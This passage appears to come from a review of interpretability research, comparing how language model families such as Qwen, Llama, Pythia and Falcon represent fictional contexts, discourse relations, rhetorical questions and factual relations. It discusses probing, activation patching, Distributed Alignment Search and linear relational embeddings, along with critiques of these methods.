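After the two statements about the cup, the text mentions it again ("Consider the cup"). Steele and colleagues trained linear probes on the activation at that later mention, with 240 items per run and four possible colours. In Qwen, the probes identified the real colour 96% of the time and the painted colour 94% of the time, while guessing would be right 25% of the time. Across the nine contexts, accuracy for the unreal colour ranged from 89% to 95%.

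Accuracy stayed at least 15 points above chance when the unreal colour was not the last one mentioned, so the probes were not just picking up the most recent colour. With four different wordings for each context, accuracy fell to between 69% and 84%, compared with 25% to 27% for probes with shuffled labels. The fixed wording had therefore inflated the scores, but most of the result remained without it.

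However, the colours are only loosely tied to the cup. When the text also gave a bowl a real and a painted colour, the activation at "cup" revealed the bowl's colours almost as well as the cup's. The cup's advantage was 7 points in Qwen and 9 in Pythia, and it disappeared within about 16 sentences of filler. Steele and colleagues infer that the models look up the colour again when they need it, much as the models in the box experiments seemed to work out a box's contents only when asked.

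They also tested whether object and context combine additively. Adding one part for the object and one for the context explained 92% to 95% of the variation in all three models. This is useful evidence that the models arrange object and context similarly, but if most of the variation comes from the object's name, the fit would be high whatever the context contributed.

### Distributed Alignment Search

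To test whether the models use this information, Steele and colleagues applied Distributed Alignment Search, a method from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023). This method searches directly for the subspace in which patching works best, whereas principal component analysis and partial least squares find a subspace without any patching.

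Each training example needs a base text, whose run the researcher edits, and a source text, which supplies the replacement. If the rows of V are k perpendicular directions of length 1, the edit is

h* = h_base + Vᵀ(V h_source − V h_base)

This replaces the k coordinates inside the subspace and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researcher also specifies what the model should answer after the edit. For example, a question that names no context normally gets the real colour, "blue", but should get "green" after a patch from a text about a painting. The search starts with an arbitrary V and adjusts it by gradient descent to reduce the difference between the model's answers and the desired ones, while the model's weights stay fixed. The final score is the share of new texts on which the edit produces the desired answer.

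In Qwen, patching along one learned direction changed the answer to the painted colour 88% of the time. Using two learned directions raised this to 97%, and using four raised it to 100%. The difference between the average activations for painting and reality changed the answer only 58% of the time, the same rate as a random direction. Steele and colleagues attribute the high rate for random directions to leakage, because the source text contains the painted colour and their full-strength patch transfers some of that information in any direction.

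### From one context to another

If each kind of context had its own mechanism, a subspace trained on hypotheticals should not work on beliefs. Steele and colleagues trained eight-dimensional subspaces on five of the nine contexts, one at a time, and applied each of them unchanged to the others. They summarized the outcome with a transfer index:

index = (rate in other contexts − random rate) / (rate in the same context − random rate)

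The rates are the shares of answers that flip to the unreal colour. An index of 0 means that a subspace does no better in a new context than a random subspace of equal size, and 1 means that it does as well as in its own context. Random subspaces flipped 28% to 38% of answers, while trained subspaces flipped every answer in their own context in all three models. In other contexts, Qwen's trained subspaces flipped about 83% of answers. With a random rate of 37%, Qwen's index is (0.83 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or 0.73.

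| Model | Transfer index, average of three runs | Lowest and highest run | Answers flipped in other contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67 and 0.78 | 81% to 85% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.88 and 0.89 | 92% |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66 and 0.74 | 79% to 84% |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to call the mechanism unified if the index reached 0.7. All three models' averages did, though some Qwen and Falcon runs fell short. Four dimensions gave nearly the same results as eight. Subspaces trained on the past also worked on the future, flipping 81% to 90% of answers. In all three models, the subspaces trained on paintings transferred worst.

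The patching results therefore agree across families, since within each model a subspace trained on one kind of context also controls others. But Steele and colleagues did not transfer a subspace from one model to another, so the table doesn't show that Qwen and Falcon arrange the contexts in the same way.

The index is also a poor guide to how well a model keeps contexts apart. Pythia has the highest index, yet it did no better than chance when Steele and colleagues asked the models for colours in texts with one to four contexts. Qwen was right at least 85% of the time. Falcon has the lowest index, but its contexts look the most alike when measured with a probe trained to tell one context from reality. Such probes scored 0.76 on other contexts in Falcon and about 0.60 in Qwen and Pythia.

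Probes transferred better between related contexts, such as the past and yesterday, than between unrelated ones. Belief was no further from hypotheticals than from the other groups. This fits Fauconnier's view better than the idea of a sharp boundary around belief. However, each group had only two or three contexts, and none of the texts tested substitutions like Twain for Clemens.

### Context or colour?

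The transfer has a simpler possible explanation. The source text in these experiments contains the unreal colour, so a patch could produce "green" either by switching the model from reality to the painting or by just passing on "green". A subspace that encodes the colour the model is about to name would work equally well for paintings, beliefs and hypotheticals, because the word is the same in all of them.

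The choice of layers makes this a serious possibility. In Qwen, the attention heads that add the colours to the output are in layers 31 to 33, and Steele and colleagues patched at layer 34. In Pythia, those heads are in layers 16 to 20, and the patch was at layer 19. Falcon is the only model where the patch clearly came before the heads, at layer 13 with the heads in layers 19 to 21. Steele and colleagues picked Qwen's layer from an initial scan of results, but picked the other two by a rule of thumb that puts the patch a little past the middle of the model. The three indices therefore differ in stage of processing as well as in model family.

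Patching from a source with a third colour can distinguish the two explanations. If the source describes a red painted cup and the painted colour in the base text is green, a subspace that carries colour should produce "red", and one that selects the context should produce "green". In Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the answer changed to the base text's painted colour, and the source's colour appeared at most 13% of the time. In the 3B model, a subspace trained on "in the painting" also worked with "shows", "depicts" and "according to" in at least 98% of cases, without ever producing the source's colour.

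So Qwen seems to have a subspace that selects the painting. But this control covers only paintings and only Qwen, and it does not test transfer between kinds of context. In Pythia and Falcon, the transfer could still come from a shared code for colours.

A related experiment gives more reason for doubt. Steele and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2-7B to compare what a character believes now with what the character "used to believe". This time they checked for the source's colour, and it never appeared. Each subspace always switched the model to its own colour and never worked for the other belief. They conclude that a combined context such as a past belief gets its own selector. But if present and past beliefs need separate selectors, it is surprising that one selector serves beliefs, hypotheticals and yesterday. The two experiments used different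 models and layers, so their results don't contradict each other. Repeating the transfer experiment with third colours in all three families would show how much of the index reflects context.

### Can the search create what it finds?

Because Distributed Alignment Search optimizes the effect of patching, it might find a subspace that changes the answer in the desired way but plays no such role in the model's ordinary processing. Geiger and colleagues tested for this by running the search on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search failed in small networks but succeeded more and more as they made the hidden layer far larger than the 16-number input.

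Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of the objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The search normally uses a rotation to separate the relevant coordinates from the rest. If it can use any reversible function instead, then under fairly mild assumptions it can match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. With a flexible enough function, they also perfectly matched untrained Pythia models, which couldn't perform the task, to an algorithm for completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the right name.

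Their results cast less doubt on searches that use linear maps, which came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model. Even the flexible maps did badly when the test sentences used names absent from the training sentences, so success on new material is some evidence against a spurious fit.

Linear searches have a related weakness, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, identified. Suppose an activation has only two coordinates. One distinguishes painting from reality, but later layers ignore it. The other controls the answer, but is 0 in every ordinary text. A painting text then has the activation (1, 0) and a reality text (−1, 0). Patching from the painting text along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 changes the reality text's activation to

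(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The answer coordinate has moved from 0 to 1, so the answer changes, even though the model never connected the two coordinates. Makelov and colleagues found such a direction inside the feed-forward layers of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They argue that this problem is less likely with patches to the main activation between layers, the kind Steele and colleagues use.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that such directions are simply facts about how networks represent things. They add that the GPT-2 patches in those layers produced the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. But in November, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, reported spurious links of this type in trained models, for grammatical agreement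 and two-digit addition. They used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Requiring a linear map therefore protects less against spurious links than it seemed to when Steele and colleagues wrote in July.

Steele and colleagues answer the 2025 objection in a companion paper, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). It uses texts in which Anna believes a cup is blue but the cup is really red, with the clauses in random order. Most of the models are larger, because those with about 3 billion parameters were unreliable at inferring a belief from what a character had seen. Qwen2.5-3B was right 87% of the time on that task, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the order of events.

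Their first two replies are that they kept the map linear and compared every effect with that of random subspaces. Neither precaution rules out a spurious link, since a random subspace would rarely contain one. They rely more on the pattern of transfer. At the word for the colour, a subspace trained on belief also controlled answers about reality, with 95% of its original effect in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral-7B and 87% in OLMo-2-7B. At the end of the question, separate subspaces selected belief and reality. Each always switched the model to the right colour from the text and never introduced the source's colour, but had at most 16% of that effect on the other subspace's questions. An accidental fit would be unlikely to produce the same division in three families. The source's colour differed in all three, so this is also better evidence of agreement between families than the transfer index.

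Finally, Steele and colleagues deleted the selecting subspace from ordinary runs. In OLMo-2-7B, accuracy fell from 96% to 0% on belief questions and from 100% to 2% on reality questions. In Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from 60% to 0% and from 77% to 2%. Deleting a random subspace, or the one for the other kind of question, had little effect. They take this as proof that the models normally use these subspaces.

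The deletion test is their best reply, since it copies nothing from another text, but a spurious direction could pass it too. In the two-coordinate example, deleting the diagonal from (−1, 0) leaves (−½, ½). This moves the answer coordinate away from 0 in the same direction as the patch did, but half as far. A more direct check would isolate the part of the subspace that changes the answer and test whether activations in that part differ between belief questions and reality questions in unedited runs.

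## Cause, contrast and other relations between clauses

Texts link statements to one another as well as people to places. In each of these pairs, the second sentence has a different relation to the first:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Relation | Connective that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jose moved to Berlin. | He had found work there. | Cause | because |
| Jose moved to Berlin. | Sean stayed in Perm. | Contrast | but |
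| Jose has a new flat. | It has two rooms and a balcony. | Elaboration | specifically |

A writer can state these relations with a connective such as "because" or leave readers to infer them from the content. Linguists call a relation explicit if a connective signals it and implicit otherwise.

The four main annotation frameworks classify relations differently. A restatement or summary in Rhetorical Structure Theory is labeled an equivalence in the Penn Discourse Treebank. The Treebank annotates attribution ("Ana said that ...") separately, while the other frameworks count it as a discourse relation. Some datasets use one label for both similarities and differences. A pair of clauses can also fit two labels in one scheme. The 17 merged classes of Eichin and colleagues distinguish cause, where one event leads to another, from explanation, where one statement gives the reason for another. The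 example of Jose's new job could be either.

### Attention scores in 23 models

Eichin and colleagues applied their classes to DISRPT, a collection of 26 datasets with 224,281 annotated relations in 13 languages. More than half of the relations are in English. They ran the documents through 23 models and, for each model, trained a probe to classify the relation between two stretches of text.

The probe receives three numbers from each attention head. One is the highest attention score between a token in the second stretch and a token in the first. The other two are the highest scores within each stretch. If a is the list of these numbers for all heads, the probe computes

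y = σ(W₂ tanh(W₁a + b₁) + b₂)

with one output per class. Since the probe is nonlinear and receives no activations, its accuracy is no evidence of a linear subspace.

The table gives each probe's average accuracy over the datasets. The head counts come from the models' published configurations.

| Model | Attention heads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 49.1% |
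| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 50.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5,120 | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,560 | 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 5,120 | 56.9% |
| BLOOM-560M | 384 | 38.1% |
| BLOOM-1.1B | 384 | 38.3% |
| BLOOM-3B | 960 | 43.0% |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 960 | 43.8% |
| BLOOMZ-7.1B | 960 | 42.9% |
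| Aya-23-8B | 1,024 | 52.1% |
| Aya-23-35B | 2,560 | 58.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 1,024 | 53.8% |
| Aya-Expanse-32B | 2,560 | 56.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1,280 | 52.2% |
| EMMA-500 (7B) | 1,024 | 51.3% |
| Phi-4 (15B) | 1,600 | 51.6% |

Llama and Qwen differ in accuracy by at most a point at 7 to 8 billion parameters and at 70 to 72 billion. Among the smaller models, Llama leads by 3 to 4 points. Accuracy rises steadily with size in both families, and Eichin and colleagues describe the increase as log-linear, meaning each doubling in size adds a similar amount.

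However, larger models usually have more heads, which give the probe more numbers to work with (1,008 from the smallest Qwen model and 15,360 from the largest). Three pairs of models in the table have the same number of heads but different sizes, and the scores within each pair are close. Qwen2.5-1.5B is three times as large as Qwen2.5-0.5B, but both score 42.0%. BLOOM-1.1B and BLOOM-7.1B are each about twice as large as the model above it in the table, but they gain only 0.2 and 0.8 points. Accuracy rises by 4.7 points between BLOOM-1.1B and BLOOM-3B, where the number of heads also rises, from 384 to 960.

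Much of the apparent effect of model size may therefore come from the length of the probe's input. Input length may also explain much of Llama's lead among the small models, since Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-3B have similar numbers of heads and score 46.3% and 45.9%. Giving every probe an input of the same length, for example from 300 randomly chosen heads, would better separate the effect of model size from that of input length.

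The effect of multilingual training is also hard to isolate. Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model from Cohere, has the best score, 2.6 points above Qwen2.5-32B, which has the same number of heads. EMMA-500, a Llama 2 model that other researchers trained further on 546 languages, beats the newer Llama-3.1-8B by 1.2 points, also with the same number of heads. Microsoft's Phi-4, which Eichin and colleagues class as English-only, is 2.9 points behind Qwen2.5-14B, but it has 320 fewer heads. However, BLOOM has the worst score even though it was designed to be multilingual. Llama 3 also does no worse than Qwen2.5, although it officially supports 54% of the languages in the data and Qwen2.5 supports 77%. These models differ in so many other ways that multilingual training is only a plausible reason for Aya's lead.

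Eichin and colleagues compared their probes with DisCoDisCo, a classifier that won a 2021 competition on this task. A single version trained on all the data scored 47.9%, and 14 of the 23 probes did better. But separate versions for each dataset averaged 65.7%, higher than any probe. Models also do poorly when they have to answer in words. In conference slides, Li (2026) reports that reasoning models, including Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, score roughly 10% to 30% below specially trained systems on a set of discourse tasks.

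Only Aya-23-35B has layer-by-layer results. Accuracy rose quickly in the early layers and levelled off around layers 10 to 15. In later layers it fell by 5% to 10% for most European languages and by almost half for Turkish and Thai. Contrast and purpose were the easiest classes, with peaks around layers 10 to 20, while evaluation and explanation stayed low throughout. Without the same results for Llama and Qwen, we can't tell whether the families process these relations at similar depths.

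### What "because" gives away

Two models can reach the same accuracy just by recognizing connectives. If "because" joins two clauses, the second almost certainly gives a cause or reason, and any competent language model can distinguish "because" from "but".

Suppose a test set has 100 causal pairs and 100 contrasting pairs. Eighty of the causal pairs contain "because", 80 of the contrasting pairs contain "but", and the other 40 pairs have no connective. A probe that detects only these two words would classify the first 160 pairs correctly and about half of the other 40 by chance. It would score about 90% overall in both Llama and Qwen, but only about 50% on the pairs without a connective. Only those 40 pairs can show whether either model represents causation separately from the word that signals it.

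*Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (2026) tests models' answers in separate tasks for sentences with a causal marker such as "due to" and sentences that only imply a cause. Eichin and colleagues break down their results by language, dataset and class, but not by whether a connective is present, so their study doesn't provide this comparison for Llama and Qwen.

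The Thai dataset gives a rough idea of how much connectives could help, because its annotators labelled only explicit relations. The probe for Aya-Expanse-8B scored 76.4% on it, compared with 53.8% on average, even though the model doesn't officially support Thai. Connectives may not explain the whole difference, since the Thai dataset is also fairly large and consists entirely of news.

A probe that Eichin and colleagues trained only on English scored 48.2% on Portuguese and 49% on Spanish, which seems to count against a simple dependence on vocabulary. The probe receives attention scores rather than words, so it can't have learned to detect the English word "because". But it could still be relying on connectives, since a head that attends strongly to them in English may do the same in Spanish.

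Differences in format between datasets can account for an entire probing result. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026), probes perfectly distinguished a model's activations for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, but each kind of reasoning came from a different dataset with its own format. Removing the effect of format reduced accuracy to chance.

### Switching connectives in GPT-2

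*Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) gave GPT-2 medium a choice between two sentence endings to find out which parts of a model use discourse relations. For example, "Bob is hungry, so" should end with him going to the canteen, while "Bob is hungry, but" should end with the canteen being closed. GPT-4o-mini wrote the alternative endings, and the full dataset has 27,754 such contrasts. Miao and Kan first fine-tuned GPT-2 on part of this data, which brought its accuracy to about 80%.

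They looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between components that is enough to produce the behaviour. They ran the model on the "but" version and estimated how much the answer would change if a single connection carried its signal from the "so" version:

effect of a connection ≈ (z_so − z_but)ᵀ ∇L

Here z is the output of the component at the start of the connection. L is a measure of the answer, and its gradient ∇L measures how sensitive L is to small changes in the input to the component at the other end. The formula approximates patching for all connections at once, which made the search about a thousand times faster.

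Miao and Kan then patched the connections with the largest effects and measured the score difference between the two endings. They divided this by the difference in an ordinary "so" run and called the result faithfulness. It is 100% when patching fully restores the original preference and negative when the model still prefers the "but" ending. Patching about 200 connections, roughly 0.2% of the total, gave about 90% faithfulness for most relations. Circuits from the Penn Discourse Treebank also worked on texts from other frameworks, though less well on dialogues from an online board game.

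It isn't clear how much of such a circuit is specific to discourse. For comparison, Miao and Kan tested a circuit for an unrelated task, completing "John and Mary went to a bar. Mary gave a beer to" with "John", and it reached a faithfulness of about 50%. The unrelated circuit therefore switched the model's preference, since any value above zero means that the model prefers the "so" ending on average. The circuits for different discourse relations also shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, but the amount of overlap did not predict how well one relation's circuit worked for another (r = −0.007).

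All of this would be expected if much of the circuit just carries the identity of the connective forward and matches it with an ending. The two runs differ only in the connective, so patching cannot distinguish the word from the relation it expresses. Miao and Kan do find connections between the middle and upper layers that are absent from their circuits for negation, antonyms and other linguistic features, and they regard these connections as more abstract. They tested only two sizes of GPT-2, so the study does not compare model families.

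### "So" and "yet" in Llama and Mistral

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, made the connective less informative about the answer. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI, had to fill a gap with "able" or "unable":

| First clause | After "so" (causation) | After "yet" (antithesis) |
|---|---|---|
| He slept well last night | able to run this morning | unable to run this morning |
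| She breaks rules | unable to join the team | able to join the team |

They use "antithesis" for an outcome that contrasts with what the first clause leads a reader to expect. In the first row, "so" goes with "able", but in the second it goes with "unable", so a model has to use both the connective and the first clause. Without worked examples in the prompt, Llama scored 0.96 and Mistral 0.80 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

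The design also makes a linear probe more informative. Let c be 1 for "so" and −1 for "yet", and let v be 1 for a favourable first clause and −1 for an unfavourable one. The right answer is c × v, where 1 means "able" and −1 means "unable". No weighted sum of c and v gets all four combinations right. If a linear probe does, the model must already have combined the connective with the meaning of the first clause.

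Bhattacharyya and Wein trained separate probes on the outputs of Llama's attention heads. At the connective, the probes on two layer 3 heads predicted the answer almost perfectly. This would be strong evidence that Llama combines the clause and the connective early if the probes' data mixed both rows of the table, but if the data had only favourable clauses, a probe would just need to detect "so".

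The relation still can't be separated from the connective, because every causal sentence contains "so" and every antithesis contains "yet". The experiment can show how a model uses a connective to choose an answer, but not how it represents a causal relation when no word marks it.

The patching results have a similar limit. In Llama, swapping activations at the connective between the two versions reversed the answer in the early to middle layers but not in the later ones. Swapping them at the last token flipped the answer around layer 15 of 32. Bhattacharyya and Wein conclude that the earlier layers encode the relation at the connective and that later ones pass on a decision. But patching the first layer at "so" with the activation from "yet" is much the same as typing "yet", so an early effect is inevitable. Any model of this design also has to move the information from the connective to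 the last token to answer. The patching is informative about the depth at which this happens, and the detailed results are mostly for Llama.

The connections involved also depend on the prompt. Using a version of Miao and Kan's method, Bhattacharyya and Wein listed the 1,000 most important connections with and without worked examples in the prompt. The two lists overlapped by 51% overall, but by only 33.9% for unfavourable clauses. If a small change of prompt can replace half the list within one model, a difference between the circuits of two families would be hard to interpret unless the prompts matched very closely.

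### Inferences without a connective

Some relations between sentences have no connective to give them away. Aljaafari, Valentino and Freitas (2026), in *Is Inference Mediated by Distinct Semantic Structures in LLMs?*, tested whether models represent the kind of change that turns a valid inference into an invalid one. They used two Qwen models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Gemma 3, but no Llama model. In their example, the premise is that a company hired three new engineers last month, and the original hypothesis, that it hired new engineers, follows from it. Six operations change the hypothesis:

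| Operation | The company ... | Assigned label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | did not hire new engineers | Contradiction |
| Antonym | fired new engineers | Contradiction |
| Quantity | hired no new engineers | Contradiction |
| More general term | hired new staff | Neutral |
| More specific term | hired new software engineers | Neutral |
| Related term | hired new designers | Neutral |

The fourth hypothesis is labeled incorrectly. A company that hired engineers did hire staff, so the hypothesis still follows from the premise. If many of the 300 examples for this operation have the same problem, testing whether steering produces the "right" label for it means little.

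For each example, Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the last-token activation for the original pair from the activation for the changed pair. They found a four-dimensional subspace for each operation and trained a linear classifier on the projections. At the best layers, the classifier identified the operation with 84.8% to 99.0% accuracy in the four models, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Some of these operations can also be identified from single words, since "not" signals a negation and "no" a change of quantity. But a classifier that used only these two words would get two of the six operations right and guess among the other four, for an accuracy of 50%. The results are well above that, so they are better evidence of models linearly encoding a relation between sentences than the connective studies are. This evidence consists of decoding results that agree across three families,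 on sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to a fixed pattern.

The subspaces are harder to interpret because Aljaafari and colleagues subtracted the average change for each operation before looking for its subspace. If negation shifted every activation by the same vector, subtracting the average would leave nothing, and the subspace would be arbitrary even though negation had a perfectly consistent direction. This might be why negation's subspace was hardly selective. Changes from negation were on average only 1.03 times as strong in it as changes from other operations. For the move to a more general term, the ratio in its own subspace was 2.13.

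Steering along an operation's direction changed the predicted label in the Qwen models and Phi-3 but almost never in Gemma, which is puzzling because Gemma had the most selective subspaces. Aljaafari and colleagues suggest that a structure can be present without being easy to control. A simpler possibility is that even the longest vectors they added may be too short for Gemma. They used lengths of 5, 10 or 20 in every model, although activations can be much longer in one model than in another. In a further check with lengths of 0.5 to 2, the effects shrank substantially. Scaling the vectors to the typical length of each model's activations would test this explanation.

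The models also differed in which components pushed the output towards the label. Attention contributed most in Phi-3, and the feed-forward layers contributed most in Gemma. In the smaller Qwen model, the balance between the two depended on the operation, while in the larger one it was fairly even. Aljaafari and colleagues conclude that the models have "a shared representational phenomenon, but not a shared circuit".

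### Equal accuracy along different directions

Even within one model, two probes for the same property can succeed by using different information. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to tell rhetorical questions from real requests for information, mainly in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their two datasets contained 4,997 questions from Twitter and 971 from Reddit.

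Probes trained and tested on the Twitter dataset had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.85 to 0.9, where chance is 0.5. Those trained and tested on Reddit scored 0.8 to 0.85. When Yao and colleagues applied each probe to the other dataset, the scores were still around 0.7 to 0.8. This does not by itself show that each model has a single direction for rhetorical questions.

However, the Twitter and Reddit directions were quite different. Their cosine was typically 0.2 to 0.4 in both models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. Yao and colleagues also ranked the same questions with both probes and compared the top fifth of each ranking. The overlap (questions in both top fifths divided by questions in either) was often below 0.2. At 0.2, the top fifths share a third of their questions, compared with a fifth expected by chance.

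In Qwen, the Reddit direction ranked highly questions that advance a long argument, such as "Who but us cares?" in a critique of human self-importance. The Twitter direction ranked highly short, abrupt questions such as "Wait, what?". It also ranked a genuine request for information second among all the Reddit examples, apparently because of the question's form.

A probe can transfer well without finding the same direction. Suppose that rhetorical questions in a dataset score, on average, two standard deviations higher than other questions on a direction for argument and, independently, one standard deviation higher on a direction for abruptness, and that the cosine between the two directions is 0. If the scores are normally distributed, a probe for argument has an area under the curve of 0.92. A probe for abruptness, trained on another dataset, has an area of 0.76, which is a respectable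 transfer score.

In both Qwen and Llama, the two datasets give different directions. Yao and colleagues report similar results for smaller Qwen and Llama models. They tested steering only in Qwen3-32B, where the Twitter direction made the model's follow-up questions more rhetorical. GPT-5.1 rated how rhetorical these questions were at about 7 on a ten-point scale. The two families therefore agree in decoding and in how strongly the directions depend on the data, but there is no patching or steering result for Llama.

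Similar probe accuracies also don't show that two model families represent discourse relations in the same way. Eichin and colleagues' probes scored 50.1% on Llama-3.1-8B and 49.8% on Qwen2.5-7B. At these accuracies, the two probes could classify nearly all the same pairs correctly, or almost entirely different ones. For example, one might recognize causes but miss contrasts, while the other does the reverse. Comparing their errors would be an easy first check. To compare geometry, a researcher could average each model's activations for each of the 17 classes, using only pairs without connectives, and test whether the 136 distances between the class averages are correlated across the two models.

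## Relations between facts learned in training

Language models learn some facts, such as the capital of France, during training rather than from the prompt. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, by Hernandez and colleagues, describes the linear relational embedding, an affine map from subject to object. Most studies of such facts build on this map.

### One matrix and one offset per relation

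Let s be the activation at the last token of "France" in an early or middle layer, and F(s) the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "Paris". F includes everything the model computes in between, so in general it is far from linear. Hernandez and colleagues approximated it with

F(s) ≈ βWs + b

They estimated the matrix W and the offset b from eight example subjects. For each one they computed the Jacobian Jᵢ, a matrix that records how much each number in F(s) changes when a number in s changes slightly. Then they averaged over the examples:

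W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

With one example and β = 1, this approximation is the tangent to F at that point. Averaging works well only if the tangents at France, Japan and Peru are nearly the same, which is what it means here for "capital of" to be linear. β corrects the average slope, which tends to be too shallow.

Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula gives the same first token as the full model, counting only facts the model gets right. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, average faithfulness over 47 relations was 0.43 with β = 1 and 0.59 with β = 2.25. It was 0.17 with β = 0, where the formula gives the same answer for every subject. W comes from the model's derivatives rather than from a fit to the right answers, so memorized labels can't explain a high score.

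Hernandez and colleagues also ran the formula backwards to change the model's answers. To make GPT-J answer that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they added this vector to the activation at the end of his name:

Δs = W†(o′ − o)

Here o and o′ are the final-layer activations for "trumpet" and "guitar", and W† is an approximate inverse of W. Averaged across the relations, such edits made the new object the model's top answer 81% of the time.

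### Capitals, parents and chief executives

Faithfulness was above 0.6 for almost half of the relations in GPT-J, but some relations failed completely. For company CEOs, no linear method that Hernandez and colleagues tried got above 6%, although GPT-J correctly named dozens of CEOs. In October 2026, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the measurement on OLMo 3 7B. Many of the same relations succeed and fail in both models:

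| Relation | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness in GPT-J | Faithfulness in OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| City's country | 21 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Pokémon's evolution | 44 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
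| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Across the 28 relations that both studies cover, the published scores have a rank correlation of about 0.78. Neither study reports this figure, which was calculated from their tables. The studies tuned β and the layer differently, so the rankings are more comparable than the scores themselves.

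Hernandez and colleagues suggest that a linear code at a single layer cannot capture a relation with a very large range of answers, such as the names of people or companies. The table mostly fits this explanation, but Pokémon evolutions score low in both models despite having only 44 possible answers.

The only results for Llama are rank correlations. Hernandez and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B, and ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model. The correlation was 0.85 between GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 0.71 between GPT-J and LLaMA, and 0.58 between GPT-2 XL and LLaMA. So the same relations tend to be linear in all three models, though LLaMA's ranking differs more from the other two than they do from each other.

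Some of that difference may come from the scoring. The GPT-J and GPT-2 tokenizers produce the same number of distinct first tokens for every relation that Hernandez and colleagues list, while LLaMA's often produces fewer. The models also differ in which facts they recall. LLaMA-13B named about 614 of 994 mothers correctly and GPT-2 XL about 84, so the "mother" score covers a very different set of people in each model.

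Scoring only the first token can also make a relation look linear when it isn't. Rohweder and colleagues at first found scores of 1.00 for presidents' birth and election years in OLMo 3, but the tokenizer had made the space before the year a separate token, so both the formula and the model were predicting a space. After correction, the scores were 0.74 and 0.79. For the university a person attended, OLMo 3 predicted "University" for 54 of 91 people, so the formula could often match the model without using any information about the person.

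In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) handled longer answers by averaging over all the object's tokens. They used the inverted formula to get a direction for each object, such as "located in France", and assigned each subject to the object whose direction matched best. Average accuracy was 0.81 in both Llama 2 7B and GPT-J. Edits along these directions worked 78% of the time in Llama 2 and 84% in GPT-J. Equal average accuracy doesn't show that the same relations are easy in both models. The average also leaves out one-to-one relations such as capitals, because they have no second subject to test a direction on.

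Linearity may also depend on the wording of the prompt. Hernandez and colleagues found that wording made little difference for four relations in GPT-J (0.84 to 0.87 for capitals). But *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports that linearity varies with the model, the layer and the wording.

### Synonyms, antonyms and categories

Relations between word meanings are also part of what a model learns in training. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, took word pairs from WordNet, a lexical database, and put them in neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together". They then trained linear probes to classify the pairs, with 20% accuracy expected from guessing. The table gives each model's accuracy at its best layer:

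| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy (opposite) | happy, sad | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy (more specific) | dog, beagle | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy (more general) | dog, animal | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy (same meaning) | happy, joyful | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| None | dog, table | 55% | 68% | 93% |

Diera and Scherp conclude that antonymy is the easiest relation and synonymy the hardest in all three models. Their results clearly support this for antonymy, but not for synonymy in Llama, where synonymy is only one point below hypernymy at the best layer, with an uncertainty of three points, and six points above it on average across layers. The models differ in size by a factor of more than 100, so differences between them could come from either family or size. Antonyms may be easier partly because of their spelling, since English forms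 many of them with a prefix, as in "happy" and "unhappy".

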